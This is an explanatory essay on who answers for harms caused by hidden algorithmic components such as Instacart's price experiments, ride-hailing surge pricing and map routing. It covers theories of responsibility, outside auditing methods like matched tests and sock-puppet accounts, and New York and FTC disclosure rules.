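# Responsibility for harms from AI hidden in everyday infrastructure

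## How a hidden AI component leaves a harm with no one to answer for it

Grocery apps, map services and social networks contain software that makes small decisions about people, such as what price to show, which road to suggest or which post to put at the top. An AI component is a part of such a service that scores, predicts, ranks or chooses automatically. Some AI components learned their behavior from data (machine learning), and others follow fixed rules that a programmer wrote. When one of them causes harm, somebody has to explain what happened, put it right and perhaps pay. Lawyers, philosophers and regulators have argued for decades about who should do this, and the question is harder to settle when the people affected do not know that the component exists.

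In September 2025, volunteers opened Instacart, a US grocery delivery app, at the same time and looked up the same dozen eggs at one Safeway store in Washington, D.C. Some saw a price of $3.99, while others saw $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, according to *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), a report by the economic think tank Groundwork Collaborative, which ran the test with Consumer Reports and More Perfect Union. A shopper who bought at the highest price would have paid 80 cents more than a neighbor who bought at the lowest, and would have had no reason to ask why, because the app was working normally and showed only one price, which looked ordinary for eggs.

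Instacart was selling grocers software that tested what customers would pay. On its sales page for them, *Empowering world class brands and retailers*, the company wrote, "End shoppers are not aware that they're in an experiment." The software used what Instacart calls AI to design and run the tests automatically, though the company says customers were assigned prices purely at random. Instacart stopped testing item prices in December 2025, as the Associated Press reported in *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025). It is disputable whether the shopper at $4.79 lost 80 cents. Instacart told the testers that most customers see a standard price while some see slightly more or less, so the loss depends on which of the five prices was standard, which the shopper also could not have known.

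### Ways of being hidden

An AI component is hidden when the people it affects don't know it is there or don't know what it does. They can lack this knowledge in three ways, and what would help them depends on which.

Some people, like the egg shopper, do not know that the component exists. Others know about it but cannot tell whether it acted in their case. Someone who read the news coverage in the autumn of 2025 and then opened the app would have known about price tests in general, but not whether the price they saw came from one. People can also stop noticing a tool they know about and use every day. Most drivers know that software picks their route, but few think about it on any particular road. *Invisible Influence* (Susser, 2019) draws on philosophers of technology to explain that once people are good at using a tool, they focus on the task and notice the tool again only when it breaks.

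Other people know that the component acted but not on what basis. A recent New York law requires many companies to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. Groundwork Collaborative points out that the notice leaves out which data the company used and whether the data raised or lowered the price. Uber drivers have been in a similar position. In October 2015, according to work by Calo and Rosenblat that Susser quotes, Uber removed the exact figures for surge pay (the extra money for driving at busy times) from its drivers' maps and left only the colors. Drivers could see where the software predicted demand but not what a trip there would pay.

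A general notice on the grocery app would help someone who had never heard of price tests, but it would do very little for someone who wants to know about the price of a particular carton on a particular day.

### The parties between the data and the harm

A chain of organizations usually stands between the information that goes into a component and the person who bears the result. A data source provides the information. The supplier builds the component and sells or provides it to others, and the deployer uses it in its own service. The operator is whoever is at the wheel, the counter or the review desk when the outcome occurs. The affected person is anyone whose outcome the component influenced, whether or not they are a customer.

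| | Pricing | Routing | Content ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data source | Sales records, rivals' prices, data brokers | Road authorities, map editors, drivers' phones | Users' clicks, posts and profiles |
| Supplier | Maker of the pricing software | Map company | Usually the platform itself |
| Deployer | Grocer or delivery app | Delivery or ride-hailing company | Social network, search engine or online shop |
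| Operator | Pricing manager, store clerk | Driver or courier | Moderator or ad reviewer |
| Affected person | Shopper | Driver, passenger, anyone else on the road | Reader, seller, or the subject of a post |

Real supply chains are less clear-cut than this, as Instacart's case shows. The House Oversight Committee's *Letter to Instacart* (2026) describes a company that delivers groceries, sells pricing software to retailers and uses personal data from two of the largest US data brokers. In *The Truth About Pricing Tests on Instacart*, the company replies that it uses no personal data to set item prices and that retailers control their own base prices. By that account, Instacart was the supplier at Safeway and the grocer was the deployer.

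At Target, by contrast, Instacart was both supplier and deployer. It took the store's public prices, added a charge to cover its own costs and experimented with the size of that charge. Shoppers saw Target's name on the storefront, but Target told The Independent that it "is not responsible for prices on the Instacart platform." A customer who noticed the difference and complained to Target would have reached a company that, by its own account and Instacart's, had no part in the markup.

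In routing, the problem may be at the top of the table, with software that works as its makers intended but uses outdated information. The family of Philip Paxson, who died in 2022 when he drove off a collapsed bridge in North Carolina, alleges that Google Maps directed him there. Paxson was both the operator and the affected person.

### What "responsible" can mean

People who argue about software easily shift between different senses of "responsible". In *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, Rubel, Castro and Pham distinguish these senses with a story from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. A ship's captain gets drunk and wrecks the ship. A court convicts the captain of criminal negligence, and the captain's employer has to pay for the lives and property lost.

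The captain is causally responsible because the wreck can't be explained without the drinking. Keeping the ship safe was also the captain's job, which Rubel, Castro and Pham call role responsibility. And the captain could understand the facts and act on them. Together, these three things make the captain morally responsible. Legal responsibility follows its own rules, which is why the employer has to pay despite not having steered the ship. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that people often confuse responsibility with liability, and that looking only for someone to pay compensation misses a good deal.

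One thing it misses is the duty to give an account, which means explaining one's reasons to people who have a right to ask for them. The political scientist Mark Bovens describes this as a relation in which an actor must explain and justify itself to a forum, the forum asks questions and passes judgment, and sanctions may follow. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) adopts this scheme and sets out what anyone using it must specify, which is who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. The forum can be a court, an agency, a journalist, an advocacy group or the injured people themselves.

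Cooper and colleagues also allow that the accountable actor need not be the one at fault. A society may hold a company accountable because it has money or because only it can explain the system. This is useful for hidden components because a regulator can demand an account from a grocer or a map company well before anyone has worked out who is to blame.

### How blame goes missing

Even when somebody does ask, the answer can get lost. Four ideas from the literature describe how.

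The political scientist Dennis Thompson named the "problem of many hands." Some harms result from group decisions or from circumstances that build up gradually, and *A Tech Blame Game*, from the New England Board of Higher Education, notes that searching for one culprit can then make someone a scapegoat. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996, starting from the philosopher Joel Feinberg's view that people are to blame for a harm when their own faulty action caused it. When many people contribute to a harm, the causal part of that test becomes hard to apply.

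Nissenbaum named three other barriers. Developers dismiss errors as unavoidable "bugs," people blame the computer as if it were a moral agent, and software companies keep ownership while disclaiming liability in their terms of service. Cooper and colleagues, Nissenbaum among them, argue that machine learning has made all four worse. But Nissenbaum was originally writing mostly about ordinary software, and the problem of many hands can arise without machine learning. In the egg case, by Instacart's description, a retailer's rules set a price range, engineers wrote software that tried prices within it, and a random draw put one shopper in the expensive group, so no particular person decided that she should pay $4.79.

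Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) starts from the principle that people answer only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose otherwise. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine transfers control to the operator through the operating manual. The operator then answers for the results if the machine behaves as specified, and the manufacturer answers for them if it does not.

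A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory upsets this arrangement. One of Matthias's examples is an elevator system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, the executive misses a meeting, and the company loses a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the elevator had changed its own settings. No one could have trained the errors out either, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harms they cause.

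The obvious reply is that somebody chose to install the elevator. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, saying that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such a system without a proper warning. Rubel, Castro and Pham make a similar argument about another of Matthias's examples, a learning toy robot that knocks over a child. The maker designed it, marketed it and perhaps sold it without enough testing, and people did those things for reasons they can state. They think a company that claims there is a responsibility gap may be using the idea to avoid the question of who is responsible.

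Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), goes further and says that these cases contain an abundance of responsibility. On his view, anyone who causes a harm of a kind they already had a duty to guard against must answer for it, even if they did nothing wrong. His example is a lorry driver who runs over a child through sheer bad luck. The parents may demand an explanation, and it would be callous of the driver to say that the death had nothing to do with him. The same goes for people who each contribute to a harm. Kiener imagines a self-driving car that crashes because its software speeds up at a brief gap in the fog and its tires, which the owner chose for fuel economy, grip badly in the wet. Neither the software nor the tires would have caused the crash alone, but the engineer and the owner both have to answer for it.

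This seems right but incomplete, and it closes most of the responsibility gap for hidden components. A grocer who lets software try prices within a range can foresee that somebody will pay the highest price. A ranking system that keeps learning from clicks is closer to Matthias's elevator because no one could predict which post would reach which reader, although somebody still chose what the system should maximize. But Kiener's answer does not provide a defendant. A blameless contributor can fulfill the duty by stating briefly and honestly that they took care and something still went wrong, which leaves the injured person with several explanations but no compensation.

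Blame can also fall on the wrong person. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, studied well-known accidents in automated systems and the press coverage that followed. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. According to a summary of Elish's idea by EPIC, an organization that promotes ethnography, the nearest human operator in an automated system absorbs the moral and legal blame, which protects the technology. After an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver and not the company. Hidden components often cause the same problem on a smaller scale. If routing software sends a courier the long way round, a customer whose ice cream melts gives the courier a one-star rating because they don't know about the software.

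Rubel, Castro and Pham propose the idea of agency laundering, which involves a kind of misdirection and has five conditions. A person or organization is morally responsible for some area of decisions. It gives a process, a committee or a machine a part in causing what happens there. It presents that process as neutral, relevant or reliable. This obscures its own part. As a result, it fails to account properly for events it is responsible for.

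The first example of laundering doesn't involve a computer. A department chair wants to abolish a subject without angering its teachers, so the chair hands the decision to a committee that is certain to abolish it. If the chair had delegated out of a sincere belief in shared decisions, the committee might have voted the same way, but this would not have been laundering, because the chair would have had nothing further to explain.

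The last condition also distinguishes two of Uber's practices. Uber reminds drivers that they are close to an earnings goal, and openly admits that it does this to keep them on the road. Rubel, Castro and Pham do not consider this laundering. Uber also uses machine learning to predict when surge pay is likely and prompts drivers to work then. If enough drivers turn up, the surge disappears. Travis Kalanick, then the chief executive, said of surge pricing: "We are not setting the price. The market is setting the price." But Uber had designed the surge system and sent the prompts, so a driver who went to Times Square on New Year's Eve for surge pay that never came could ask Uber to explain, and blaming the market would not be an adequate answer.

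### When nobody asks

All four ideas assume that someone complains. In *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, on the Blog of the APA, Goetze compares two people who were refused a loan. One dealt with a human adviser and can ask for reasons, dispute them and go to a supervisor or a regulator. The other was refused by a computer and can do almost none of this, but still knows that a decision was made and that it went against them. The egg shopper knows neither, and probably puts the price down to inflation, much as a driver on a dangerous road may put an accident down to bad luck.

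The duties described above mostly take effect when someone asks for an explanation. Kiener's lorry driver must explain himself when the parents ask, and Bovens's actor must answer a forum's questions. If the component is hidden, the affected person never asks, so no one has to explain or refuse to. A company can avoid explaining itself this way without lying. If it tells shoppers nothing about its software, it has made no claims to them about how neutral or reliable the software is, so it may not even fit the definition of agency laundering. Instacart had described its tests in public, but on a page for grocers. It explained them to customers in December 2025, after the volunteers had compared their screens.

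So a journalist, regulator or consumer group usually has to ask on the affected person's behalf, or sometimes a lawyer who found the component while looking for something else. Whoever asks will have to work through four questions, roughly in this order.

1. Was a component involved at all? A high price may come from a clerk's mistake, and a bad route from the driver's own choice.
2. Whose was it? The name on the screen may belong to a company that neither built the component nor chose its settings.
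3. Did it cause the harm, or would the same thing have happened without it?
4. Who must answer, and who must pay? These can be different parties, as they were for Hart's captain and the captain's employer.

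## Finding out from outside whether an algorithm shaped an outcome

People outside a company can rarely read its code or records, so they usually have to judge from results whether an algorithm was involved. A single result is nearly useless as evidence. A $4.79 price for eggs looks the same on the screen whether it came from a pricing experiment, a clerk or the wholesale market. But if forty people look up the same eggs at the same store in the same minute and see five prices, the wholesale market can't explain the differences, because it would have affected all forty.

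In a matched test, several people or accounts make the same request at the same time, and the investigator looks for differences in the results. This doesn't require the company's cooperation.

### Running a matched test

The Instacart study by Groundwork Collaborative and its partners followed six steps that would suit most tests of this kind.

1. Fix the item, the place and the time. The researchers wrote two lists of 20 groceries, one for Safeway and one for Target, with the exact size of each product. Everyone in a test shopped at the same store address. Volunteers chose in-store pickup at Safeway and entered the store's own address at Target, so that delivery to different homes could not affect the price.
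2. Recruit testers, and more of them than the analysis needs. The researchers emailed Consumer Reports members who had joined earlier projects and advertised more widely. In September 2025, 437 people took part in five tests, four by video call and one in a conference room about a mile from a Safeway in Washington, D.C. People in the room were all in one place, and their results looked the same as everyone else's.
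3. Capture the evidence while it is on the screen. Volunteers filled a cart, stopped before paying and sent in screenshots. They also answered a survey about themselves.
4. Clean the data. Only 193 of the 437 submissions were usable. Some people had not wanted to open an Instacart account. Others had picked the 18-ounce Cheerios instead of the 8.9-ounce box, or a Target in Minneapolis instead of the one in Saint Paul. It is best to write the rules for excluding files before looking at any prices, since someone who decides afterwards can create a gap or remove one.
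5. Compare. For each item and each basket, the researchers counted the different prices and measured the distance from lowest to highest.
6. Test explanations. They checked whether anything in the survey predicted who saw which price.

### How many testers

A test can miss an experiment if every tester happens to land in the same group. Suppose the software independently gives each customer a higher price with probability *p* and the normal price otherwise. The *n* testers all see the higher price with probability p^n and all see the normal price with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of missing the experiment is p^n + (1 − p)^n.

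| Share of customers shown the higher price | 10 testers | 30 testers | 60 testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 10% | 35% | 4% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 60% | 21% | 5% |
| 1% | 90% | 74% | 55% |

As a rule of thumb, if a share *p* of customers gets the higher price, testing with 3/*p* people cuts the chance of missing it to about 5%. That means 30 testers if one customer in ten gets the higher price, and 300 if one in a hundred does. Only usable submissions count. The Instacart researchers kept 44% of theirs, and at that rate an investigator who needs 30 testers would have to recruit about 68.

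The formula assumes that each tester is an independent sample. If the software sets prices by household or neighborhood, ten testers from the same household or neighborhood may count as only one.

Showing that prices vary takes far fewer testers than finding the lowest and highest prices. At the Seattle Safeway, 62% of volunteers saw Wheat Thins at $4.89, 22% at $4.69, 8% at $4.31 and 8% at $3.99. Ten testers would almost certainly have seen more than one of these prices. But there is a 43% chance that none of them would have seen $3.99, and the largest gap they found would then have been 13% or less instead of 23%. The largest gap found tends to grow with the number of testers, so it is a poor way to compare tests of different sizes.

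### What the Instacart volunteers saw

Volunteers saw more than one price for 74% of the items. On those items, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and the widest gaps, on products including peanut butter and corn flakes, were 23%. The gaps ranged from 7 cents to $2.56 per item, according to CBS News' *Instacart's AI-enabled pricing may bump up your grocery costs*. Whole baskets differed by less, about 7% on average. The same shopper could see a low price on one product and a high price on another, as when one volunteer with the cheapest cart was shown the highest price for peanut butter.

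The most telling result is that shoppers fell into groups whose members all saw the same price for every item, and therefore the same total. At the Target in Saint Paul, seven groups included all but 3% of the volunteers. About a quarter saw the lowest total, $81.24, and 5% saw the highest, $86.78. Mistakes by clerks would have scattered the prices and would not have given several strangers in different parts of the country identical price lists, so this pattern is good evidence that software set the prices.

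Some of the headline numbers need careful interpretation. At the Seattle Safeway, 92% of volunteers would have paid more than the lowest total. In slides from February 2026, the investigators contrasted that figure with Instacart's statement that most customers see the standard price, but didn't name the store. At a Target in Ohio, nearly 63% of volunteers got one of the two lowest totals, which were 38 cents apart. Even in Seattle, the 92% figure and Instacart's statement can both be true. Most volunteers there saw the highest price for Wheat Thins, and if that was the standard price, the pricing experiment was giving everyone else a discount. A single-day test can't show whether it was the standard price because it has no price from before the experiment.

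The $1,200 a year is based on Instacart's website estimate that groceries cost $363 per person per month. At that rate, a household of four spends $17,424 a year, and 7% of that is about $1,220. This is in effect how much more a family that always got the most expensive basket would pay than one that always got the cheapest.

Instacart called the figure "statistically indefensible" and said that the researchers had stretched short, random tests of one untypical basket over a whole year. The point about time is a good one, because a family that the software assigns at random would be in an expensive group some weeks and a cheap one in others, and would lose much less. The complaint about the basket is weaker, since eggs, crackers and pasta are ordinary groceries, but the yearly figure does depend on the store. The totals reported for the two Washington Safeways differ by about 4.5%, or roughly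 $780 a year, while those for Seattle differ by 8.4%, or about $1,460.

Testers should also record the crossed-out "original" price. CBS News listed Premium saltines at the Seattle Safeway among the products whose price did not vary, and everyone there could buy them for $3.99. But the crossed-out price was $5.93 for some volunteers, $5.99 for others and $6.69 for others, so the same box looked like a better bargain to some than to others.

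### Variation without a reason

To find out how the software sorted shoppers, the researchers compared average prices between groups of volunteers by age, race, gender, income and how often they used Instacart. They also ran regressions, which estimate the effect of each trait while holding the others constant. Some regressions compared only people looking at the same product. None of the traits predicted the price. The differences between groups were small and could easily have been due to chance.

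This fits Instacart's claim of random assignment by product category and store location, but the support is limited. Suppose 40 people test one store, half of them on low incomes, and four see the top price. Even if the software ignores income, those four will split three to one between the income groups about half the time. A lopsided split would therefore prove little, and a test this small could miss software that favored one group quite strongly. The researchers also had no shopping histories for the Safeway volunteers.

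The volunteers were not representative of the US population either, as the researchers acknowledged. All of them could manage a video call, a shopping app and screenshots at once, so the test would probably have missed software that charged more to people who are bad with phones.

Patents held by Instacart and by Eversight, the pricing company it bought in 2022, gave the investigators another reason for doubt. The patents mention grouping customers by purchase history, age and household income. Instacart answered that they use "overly broad language to preserve optionality," which may well be true, because companies often patent things they never build. A matched test can't distinguish random assignment from assignment by a trait that nobody measured. Doing so would require Instacart's records of who went into which group and why.

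The study was still enough to change what Instacart did. In November 2025 the researchers had 88 volunteers check two products at 15 retailers and found similar variation at Albertsons, Costco, Kroger and Sprouts. They published in December. Less than two weeks later, Instacart dropped the tests and promised that two families shopping at the same store at the same time would see the same prices. Retailers may still charge different prices at different stores. Instacart told Consumer Reports that it would keep letting grocers and food brands test promotions and discounts, so a repeat of the study would do best to start with those.

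### When the price is already moving

Groceries are an easy case because the price of eggs should not change from one minute to the next. For Consumer Reports' *Different Prices for the Same Ride*, 174 volunteers checked prices for Uber and Lyft rides in March and April 2026. On the 30 routes that volunteers checked remotely, the median gap between the lowest and highest price groups was 42.4%. Uber replied that no two of these rides were the same, because a trip is also defined by when someone requests it. Lyft said that dozens of people checking one route at once might have raised the price.

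Christo Wilson, a computer scientist who has audited both companies' prices for San Francisco, doubted that a few dozen people could have such an effect. The investigators also had evidence from 37 volunteers who priced one Lyft ride in Atlanta within the same minute. Before any discounts, some saw $12.92 or $12.94 and the others saw $14.99. Supply and demand would not normally produce two clusters like this. But the testers had no data on nearby drivers or traffic, so they could not rule out every ordinary cause. Neither company publishes how it sets fares, though both must now explain this to the Federal Trade Commission, according to James (2026), in *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*.

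The test also shows how much a few prices can change a highest-minus-lowest figure. Consumer Reports first published a median gap of 49.8%. Uber then matched the anonymized data to its own records, worked out who the volunteers were, and found three mistakes. One volunteer had set the app to advance bookings, which usually cost more. Removing that volunteer's five prices lowered the median to 42.4%. The correction was fair, but Uber's matching shows that a company may be able to identify the people who test it, so investigators should warn volunteers before they sign up.

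A matched test can't detect harms from a component that treats everyone alike. If a map still shows a bridge that has collapsed, forty phones will all suggest the same route across it, and the test will find no difference. For routing, it is usually more important to compare the app's route with the actual road.

### Test accounts

Comparing two people's feeds proves little about how a platform ranks content, because each feed reflects a long personal history. Researchers therefore use fake accounts, which computer scientists call sock puppets. They write scripts that open the accounts, watch or click according to a plan, and record what the platform recommends.

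*Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) describes 25 such accounts, set up to look like users aged 22 to 25. The researchers gave each account a political leaning and trained it on videos from channels on that side. To check whether TikTok had picked up the leaning, they collected its recommendations without playing them, since playing a video would have trained the account further. They retrained accounts that failed this check and dropped any that failed again. In *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of YouTube run from computers in Kyrgyzstan, researchers used each account only once so that nothing carried over between runs.

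The advantage of test accounts is that researchers write each account's whole history, so no real user's past behavior can distort the result, as *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) points out. Test accounts can also pose as people who would be hard to recruit. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) used them to study advertising to minors on TikTok.

But a test account only shows how the system treats an invented person, not what a particular reader saw last March, which is what an investigator of a real harm usually wants to know. The script may also be using a different product from the one the reader used. Most earlier audits of TikTok looked at the website, according to *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), whose researchers had to develop a new method for the mobile app.

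### Data donated by users

Researchers can learn what real people saw by asking them for their records. European data protection law gives people the right to a copy of the data that a company holds about them, and volunteers can pass that copy on to researchers. *Does Ad-Free Mean Less Data Collection?* (2026), for instance, used donated files to examine whether platforms collect different data from paying subscribers.

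Donated data comes from real use and can cover past events, which makes data donation the most useful of these methods after something has gone wrong. But people choose whether to donate. *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (2026) reports that willingness varies systematically between people and between services, with TikTok users less likely to finish a donation than users of YouTube, Facebook or Instagram. The files may contain private conversations with friends who never agreed to take part. The company also decides what goes into the file. A shopper's export might list every purchase but omit the prices other shoppers saw, or the reason this shopper was charged a particular price.

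### Terms of service and blocking

Many platforms forbid fake accounts and automated collection in their terms of service. Volunteers who look at their own screens mostly comply with these terms, but scripted accounts violate them, and data donation projects sometimes do too. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose browser extension let volunteers share the political ads they were shown. Facebook said the project broke its rules.

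Even where nobody enforces the terms, blocking makes the work slower and more expensive. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) used 100 rented residential internet addresses, accounts whose language and time zone matched their supposed locations, and tests of the setup against bot detectors. A regulator could pay for that, but a local newspaper or an injured person's lawyer probably couldn't. Blocking can also spoil the evidence. If a platform quietly gives suspected bots a different feed, the researcher describes that feed instead of the one people see.

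Official channels have also narrowed. X ended free access for academics in 2023, and a year later Meta closed CrowdTangle, which many researchers used to follow public posts (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*).

### Insiders

Someone who worked on the system can say how it was meant to behave, which none of the methods above can show. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave US authorities and the press thousands of internal documents she had copied, some of them about changes to the ranking of posts. When Uber argued in 2026 that its rides have no baseline price, M. Keith Chen, an economist who once led economic research at Uber and helped create its surge pricing, looked at the Consumer Reports data and said they showed one.

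Chen commented publicly on other people's data, so he took much less risk than Haugen did. Investigators can't count on a whistleblower coming forward, because whistleblowers choose when to speak and often lose their careers for it. They also know mainly their own part of the company, up to the day they left. A former engineer may be able to explain what a pricing model was for, but not which version set a price last week.

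### Asking the platform under European law

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to some data from platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU. Article 40(12) covers data that is already public. Article 40(4) lets researchers vetted by a national regulator request internal data if they need it to study a "systemic risk", such as harm to elections or to children. This internal data could in principle supply what a matched test lacks. Researchers have asked for records of the experiments that platforms run on their own users, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026).

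The EU's system for giving vetted researchers access to platform data has so far supplied very little. *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes a request for TikTok data about paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election. The team applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, and was rejected nearly four months later for failing five of seven criteria. They had not proved that they were eligible researchers, because their documents were in the wrong language for the Irish regulator, which decides on requests for TikTok data. By 19 May 2026 regulators had received 49 applications, according to *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (European Commission, 2026). In mid-September Bruns reported from a conference that regulators had not yet approved any.

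Public data is easier to get, though researchers sometimes have to go to court for it. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) reports that in February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to give the nonprofit Democracy Reporting International access to the platform's public data ahead of the Hungarian elections. The data researchers receive can also differ from what users see. According to *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026), platforms still decide which kinds of posts, accounts and historical records to include.

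Article 40 covers TikTok, Google Maps and Amazon's store, so in principle it applies to ranking, routing and pricing. Ride-hailing and grocery delivery apps were not on the 2025 list of covered services. The research must also concern a risk to society in the EU, so a request about one driver's death or one shopper's 80-cent loss would fail.

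## Deciding what to disclose, to whom and when

The 437 people who tested Instacart's prices were trying to find out something the company already knew. A legal duty to disclose would require the company to reveal it. Whoever drafts such a duty has to decide who gets the information, what it contains and when it arrives. Lawmakers have made these choices very differently, and a notice that satisfies the law can still be useless to someone trying to work out who should be held responsible for a harm.

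### Audience, content and moment

The obvious people to tell are those affected, who can then refuse a price, complain or go elsewhere, but a notice on the screen won't reach all of them. A navigation app may send traffic down a quiet street, past pedestrians who don't use it, and a ranking system may damage someone's reputation by putting a false post at the top of thousands of other people's feeds.

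A regulator can ask for details that a company would never publish, such as how it sorts its customers, and can compare thousands of outcomes instead of one. Shoppers learn nothing from this unless the regulator acts. A public register that anyone can search is a compromise. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened registers of the algorithms in their city services in 2020. A register of price tests would help outside investigators decide how many testers they need, which depends on the size of the smallest price group. They normally have to guess that size, but if a register entry gave it as 5% of customers, they would know to aim for 60 usable results.

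The least a company can disclose is that a component acted. It can also disclose the rule or goal the component applied, such as a random draw or an estimate of what the customer would pay, and the data it used. Most notices leave out the name of the organization that chose the settings, although an injured person's lawyer would want that first.

Timing determines what a person can do with the information. A shopper who is told before the outcome can still go to another store. If a notice appears with the outcome, the person can screenshot it as evidence. Afterwards, a company can explain the particular result, and the person can dispute it. The best moment also depends on the kind of system. A driver at a junction can't read about how an app chooses routes, but could use a short warning that nobody has checked the app's information about the bridge ahead for several years.

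### New York's eleven words

New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act prescribes the content down to the letter. A business that sets a price with an algorithm using a customer's personal data must display this, as the text published by the New York State Senate shows:

> THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA

The notice must appear near the price, at the same time and in the same medium. Customers of food delivery apps are among those who might see it, according to *Your Data, Your Price*, a guide by the law firm Proskauer. The law applies to anyone doing business in New York who shows such a price to a consumer there.

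Its definitions are broad. In the copy held by AGORA, a database of AI laws, an algorithm is any automated computation that follows a set of rules, which includes both a discount rule that a programmer wrote by hand and a machine-learned model. Personal data is anything that someone could reasonably link to a particular consumer or device.

Insurers and many financial institutions are exempt from showing the notice, as are companies that offer existing subscribers less than the subscription price. Ride-hailing companies can use a passenger's location without a notice if they use it only to calculate a fare from mileage and trip time.

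The state attorney general enforces the law and must first send a cease-and-desist letter that identifies the violation and how to fix it, according to the law firm Paul Weiss. If the violation continues, a court can order the company to stop and impose a penalty of up to $1,000 per violation. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 349-A* allows the court to issue its order without proof that anyone was injured. This helps when a component is hidden, because the attorney general doesn't need to find a shopper who noticed it.

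A screenshot of the notice proves that an algorithm used the customer's data to set the price, but the notice lacks most of what someone would need to assign responsibility. Groundwork Collaborative criticized it for omitting which data was used and whether the price went up or down. It also leaves out the reason for the change and its size, and it doesn't name a company, so a Target customer on Instacart would still not know whom to ask.

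### The retailers' objection

The law was due to take effect on July 8, 2025. Six days earlier the National Retail Federation, the largest US retail trade group, sued, arguing that the law forces retailers to make a misleading statement. The Federation's *Brief and Special Appendix for Plaintiff-Appellant* (2026) gives the example of a department store with too many shoes that offers a discount to people who put a pair in their online cart but did not buy it. Because the store used an algorithm and personal data, it must show the notice next to the lower price. The Federation argues that customers will assume the store looked at something sensitive, such as their health or income, and charged them more, and that some will abandon the purchase. It cites studies in which pricing algorithms lowered average prices for restaurant delivery and increased overall welfare in airline markets, though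 those algorithms did not necessarily use personal data.

The Federation also complains that the wording's passive voice suggests that machines, not people, set prices. This is a fair point, and perhaps stronger than the Federation intended, because the obvious correction is to name the company that set the price.

The legal dispute is mostly about which test applies. The First Amendment protects companies from some kinds of compelled speech, but courts are lenient toward laws requiring commercial notices that are "purely factual and uncontroversial." Under the Supreme Court's *Zauderer* test, such a requirement need only be reasonably related to a legitimate state interest and not unduly burdensome. Other regulation of commercial speech usually faces intermediate scrutiny, which requires the state to show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and regulates no more speech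 than necessary.

A federal judge in Manhattan chose the lenient test and dismissed the case on October 8, 2025. The judge wrote that the notice is "necessarily accurate" because the duty applies only when a company has set the price this way (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, 2025). The law took effect on November 10. The Federation appealed, and *Surveillance Pricing* (Singer, Stempson and colleagues, 2026) reported in April that the case was awaiting review.

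On appeal, the Electronic Privacy Information Center supported the state. Its *Brief of the Electronic Privacy Information Center as Amicus Curiae* (2026) compares the notice to calorie counts on a menu. The center argues that people who know a price is personalized may shop around, and that without a notice they have little way of knowing.

The retailers are right that the same eleven-word notice covers both discounts and surcharges, so a reader can't tell which one applies. But the law allows a store to add "you saved $10." A retailer whose algorithm gives discounts can easily correct the impression that it raised the price, while one whose algorithm raises prices has less reason to explain. The objection is therefore a better argument for a more detailed notice than for no notice.

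The appeal may matter much less by the time the court decides it. In June 2026 the legislature passed the One Fair Price Act, which would ban most prices based on personal data and drop the required notice. Godoy (2026), in *New York passes bill banning prices based on personal data*, reports that loyalty and group discounts would remain legal. According to Wilson Sonsini's *New York Legislature Passes Ban on Personalized Pricing* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul has until December 31, 2026, to act on the bill.

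A ban could be harder to defend in court than a notice. On September 29, 2026, another judge of the same federal court temporarily blocked part of a New York law on rent-setting software. The judge treated the software's price recommendations as commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny, but called the decision a "close call." Devlin (2026) considers the One Fair Price Act one of the laws most vulnerable to this reasoning in *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test*.

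### When silence breaks the law

On August 19, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices unfair and deceptive business practices, proposed a policy on how it would apply an existing law, Section 5 of the FTC Act, to personalized pricing. The FTC's *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026) starts from the premise that people who see a price on a shelf or a product page assume anyone else there at that moment would see the same one. They don't assume this about insurance or loans, where the price depends on the customer's risk, or about taxi rides, where it changes with demand.

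Under Section 5, a practice is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

1. A statement, an omission or a practice is likely to mislead the customer.
2. The customer's interpretation is reasonable in the circumstances.
3. The point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the customer does.

A retailer that personalizes a price without saying so can meet all three. The omission misleads because the shopper reasonably believes everyone gets the same price. It is material because a shopper who knew could open a private browser window, try another store or decide not to buy.

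Under the separate test for unfairness, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. In the FTC's view, the higher price may be the injury, and customers can't avoid it if the company hides what it is doing. Any benefits of personalized pricing would remain if the company disclosed it, so they don't justify the secrecy. The FTC has long accepted that a small loss to a large number of people can be a substantial injury, so eighty cents on a box of eggs could qualify.

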